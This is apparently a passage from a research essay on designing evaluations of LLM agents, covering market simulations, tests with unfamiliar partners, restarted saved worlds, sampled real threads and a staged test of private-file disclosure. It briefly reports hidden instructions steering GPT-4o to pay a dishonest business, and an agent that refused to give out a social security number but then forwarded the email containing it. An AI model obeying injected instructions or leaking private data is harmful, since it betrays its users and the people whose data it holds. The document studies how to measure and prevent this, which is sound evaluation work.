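- **Number of search results:** Going from three results to a hundred lowered customers' total gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.
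- **False claims and hidden instructions:** Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts at manipulation, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues describe the first bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. But GPT-4.1 agents chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, only a 4.5-fold advantage.

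It's also unclear how much harm this bias does. If the offers were equally good, as the businesses in the search-order test were, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents would miss better offers that arrived later. The reset makes this easy to test. A researcher could make the third offer 5%, 10% or 20% cheaper, tell the agent that more offers are coming, and see when it waits. The firm could also reorder the messages in its thread to test whether the agent gives too much weight to the first explanation it reads.

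However, resetting a market can't correct the assumptions built into it. The businesses and customers in Bansal and colleagues' market are synthetic and don't learn from earlier sales, so repeated runs can't show how real businesses would adapt. If real restaurants discovered that agents favour the first offer, they would all try to answer within a second, and speed might stop giving any of them an advantage.

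### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Developers who can run a simulated market many times may tune an agent to the partners in it, and the agent may then do badly with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a test for this problem before language-model agents became common. Their agents learned by trial and error in simple game worlds.

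In Melting Pot's example, a company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore separates the rules and physical layout of a world (the substrate) from the other agents in it (the background population). Developers may train their agents in the substrate but never with the background population. In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are a minority among unfamiliar agents, and in *resident* mode they are the majority. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability under test social generalization.

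In the more than 80 original scenarios, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own individual rewards. A developer who looked only at how well the agents cooperated during training could therefore choose the wrong method.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied the idea to language models. Twenty-five teams designed agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so that differences in score would come from the agents' designs. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones.

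Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five were significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues consider this a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. But the organisers had added some uncooperative partners to the final round, so the final scenarios may have been harder. Testing an agent that nobody had tuned on either set would help separate these explanations. The fall in its score would show how much harder the final scenarios were, and any larger fall among the contestants would suggest overfitting.

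Unfamiliar partners can also be unrealistic. The organisers based theirs on patterns such as naive generosity and stubbornness, which may not resemble the people an agent will meet. The firm should instead reserve the messages of some actual managers and suppliers for the final test.

### Restarting a saved world

A short test with unfamiliar partners usually gives an agent little history. The towns in *Emergence World* and its follow-up had plenty of history, but researchers made each intervention only once in each town. If researchers save a world just before an event, they can repeat the event and keep the history.

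The Gemini town amended its constitution 78 minutes after receiving a forged memorandum, but a single run can't show whether the agents would have passed the amendment anyway. To test this, the researchers could save the town an hour before the memorandum arrives and restart it forty times, delivering the forgery in twenty runs and a routine notice of the same length in the other twenty. They would then count how often the town passed an amendment within three hours in each group.

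Project Deal used part of this method, since its four markets began with the same people, goods and instructions. But all four started from scratch, so Anthropic could not test how an event affects a market that has already developed customs.

Restarts of one saved world share its history, so hundreds of them still describe only that world. If researchers save *w* worlds and restart each one *r* times per condition, the variance of the estimated average effect is

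τ²/*w* + 2σ²/(*wr*).

τ is the standard deviation of the event's true effect across worlds with different histories, and σ² is the variance of the outcome among restarts of the same world under the same condition. Increasing *r* reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error (the square root of this variance) for 200 restarts in total, assuming that τ is 15 percentage points and σ² is 0.25, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome.

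| Saved worlds | Restarts per condition in each world | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17 points |
| 5 | 20 | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9 points |
| 50 | 2 | 7 points |

Using ten saved worlds instead of one nearly halves the standard error, but increasing the number from ten to fifty reduces it much less. Each additional world needs its own history, which may take days to simulate, so ten would be a sensible choice here.

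The saved copy has to include the agents' memories, unread messages, scheduled tasks and anything else that could affect what they do next. The two conditions should also run at the same time, in case the developer updates the model or the news changes. But nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind, so the method works fully only when every participant is an agent.

### Sampling situations from real use

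A researcher still has to decide what goes into a saved world or a scripted thread, and Brunswik's representative design offers a way to choose. Nastase and colleagues recommend sampling both the test situations and the control conditions from natural settings. List argued earlier that for many laboratory games, a representative environment matters more for generalization than a representative sample of people.

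The firm could list all the message threads from the past three months in which someone asked the agent to release money or information. It would draw a random sample, replace private details with invented ones, and replay each thread up to the point where the agent has to decide.

The difficulty that Nastase and colleagues raise, that a representative sample may contain too few rare events, has a standard solution. Suppose there are 10,000 threads and people press the agent in 200 of them. A random sample of 200 threads would include only about four with pressure. The firm could instead draw 100 threads with pressure and 100 without, then weight the results by how common each kind is. If the agent makes an improper disclosure in 12 of the first hundred and 1 of the second, the estimated rate across all threads is

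0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2%.

The unweighted figure, 13 out of 200 or 6.5%, would be more than five times too high.

Replaying a thread becomes less realistic once the new agent answers differently from the old one. The next recorded message was a reply to the old agent, so it may make no sense. The firm can score only the first decision, or it can have a person or another model continue the conversation, but the second option brings back the problems of simulated users. Old threads also show how people treated the old agent, and staff might develop new tactics for a new one, just as people in the two-road experiment learned to use the agents' habits to their own advantage.

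### Checking a test against deployment

A design that looks realistic can still produce poor predictions. Researchers can check this directly by writing down a prediction before deployment, observing the target setting, and reporting how far off the prediction was. The prediction has to specify the agent, the people, the period and the outcome. Otherwise, researchers can too easily choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

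Suppose the firm tests five agents and then gives each a limited role in a different office. These invented figures show how often each agent discloses private information when someone presses it:

| Agent | Predicted from the test | Observed at work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 2% |
| C | 6% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 4% |
| E | 15% | 9% |

The average error is 3.2 percentage points, and every prediction is too high. The test still put the agents in nearly the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement as

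ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Only C and D have swapped places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The firm could use this test to choose an agent but not to estimate how many disclosures to expect.

Five agents is a small sample, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.9 by chance. Differences between offices could also affect the result, so the firm should assign agents to offices at random and preferably use several offices for each agent. A firm will rarely want to deploy the agents that did worst in its test, but if it deploys only the best ones, it can't check the test's results for the rest.

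Two of the larger experiments with people include parts of such a check. Ju and Aral compared raters' opinions of advertisements with clicks on X, but clicks measure how well the ads worked and are weak evidence of how an agent treats its partner. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated customers with people playing customers, which tests the simulator but does not show how the agent would do with actual customers.

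### Does an agent disclose a private file when someone presses it?

A study can combine the five designs to answer one question. Suppose the firm's agent can read personnel files, and a manager asks it for a colleague's file without having permission to see it. The firm creates a decoy file for an invented employee, with distinctive phrases that a program can search for in outgoing messages.

Quoting, summarising or attaching the file all count as disclosure. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Jarvis refused to give out a social security number and then sent the entire email that contained it, so counting refusals would be misleading. The firm should also arrange for authorised people to request the file at every stage, because an agent that refuses everyone would make no improper disclosures but would be useless.

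| Stage | Manipulation | Comparison | Outcome | Independent runs | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted thread | The manager complains about the delay and insists | Same request without the complaint | Disclosure in the next reply | 140 differently written threads, each run both ways | All 140 pairs are complete |
| Sampled threads | Real messages that put pressure on the agent stay in | Same threads with those messages removed | Disclosure in the next reply, weighted by how common each kind of thread is | 200 threads from different people | The whole sample is complete, with no replacements |
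| Unfamiliar people | Participants earn a bonus if they get the file | Participants earn the same bonus whatever happens | Disclosure within 30 minutes | 80 people, each with a fresh agent | All 80 have finished or dropped out |
| Restarted office | A manager presses for the file | The manager asks once | Disclosure by any agent within three simulated days | 10 saved offices, each restarted 10 times per condition | Three days have passed in all 200 restarts |
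| Live trial | A trained colleague presses for the decoy | The colleague asks once | Disclosure within one working day | 40 teams, 20 per condition | Every team has had one request, or a real private file leaks |

The numbers of runs come partly from a standard approximation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

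*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs per condition. If pressure raises disclosure from 5% to 15%, this is 7.84 × 0.175/0.01, or about 137, so 140 scripted threads should be enough. With 40 people per condition, the firm can expect to detect a rise from 10% to 35%. Twenty teams per condition are enough only for something like a rise from 10% to 50%, and the approximation is rougher for such small groups. The live trial could therefore confirm a large effect but would be weak evidence that a smaller one is absent.

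The restarted offices need a different calculation because they provide ten independent histories, not 200. For each office, the firm should subtract the disclosure rate without pressure from the rate with pressure. If pressure had no effect, the probability of a higher rate with pressure in at least nine of the ten offices would be about 1%.

The firm should follow the stopping rules even if early results look convincing. If there is no real effect, a researcher who checks the data five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05, will still find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The rule about a real private file protects people, so the firm should obey it whatever the effect on the statistics.

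The stages are ordered from least to most expensive. If the agent often discloses the file in the scripted thread, the firm should fix it before spending money on participants. If the agent doesn't disclose the file there, the firm should still run the later stages. If participants find new arguments, the firm can put them into new scripts and vary them one at a time, which restores most of the control it lost by letting people improvise. In the live trial, staff would have to agree beforehand to occasional unannounced tests.

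Several modest studies may also be more informative than one very large one. List describes an experiment by Huber and co-workers that randomly assigned thousands of people to different research designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Recruiting more people for any one design would have made its estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the effect differed under other designs.

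Before giving the agent to everyone, the firm should write down a prediction for ordinary use. Suppose it predicts that the agent will disclose a file in 6% of requests where someone pressures the agent. If the next three months bring 200 such requests, and they are independent, the firm should expect about 12 disclosures, and any number from 6 to 19 would be compatible with the prediction. The firm would have to search outgoing messages for private information, because counting only reported leaks could make a dangerous agent look safer than predicted. If it finds 30 disclosures, it can replay those threads and look for kinds of pressure that its tests left out.
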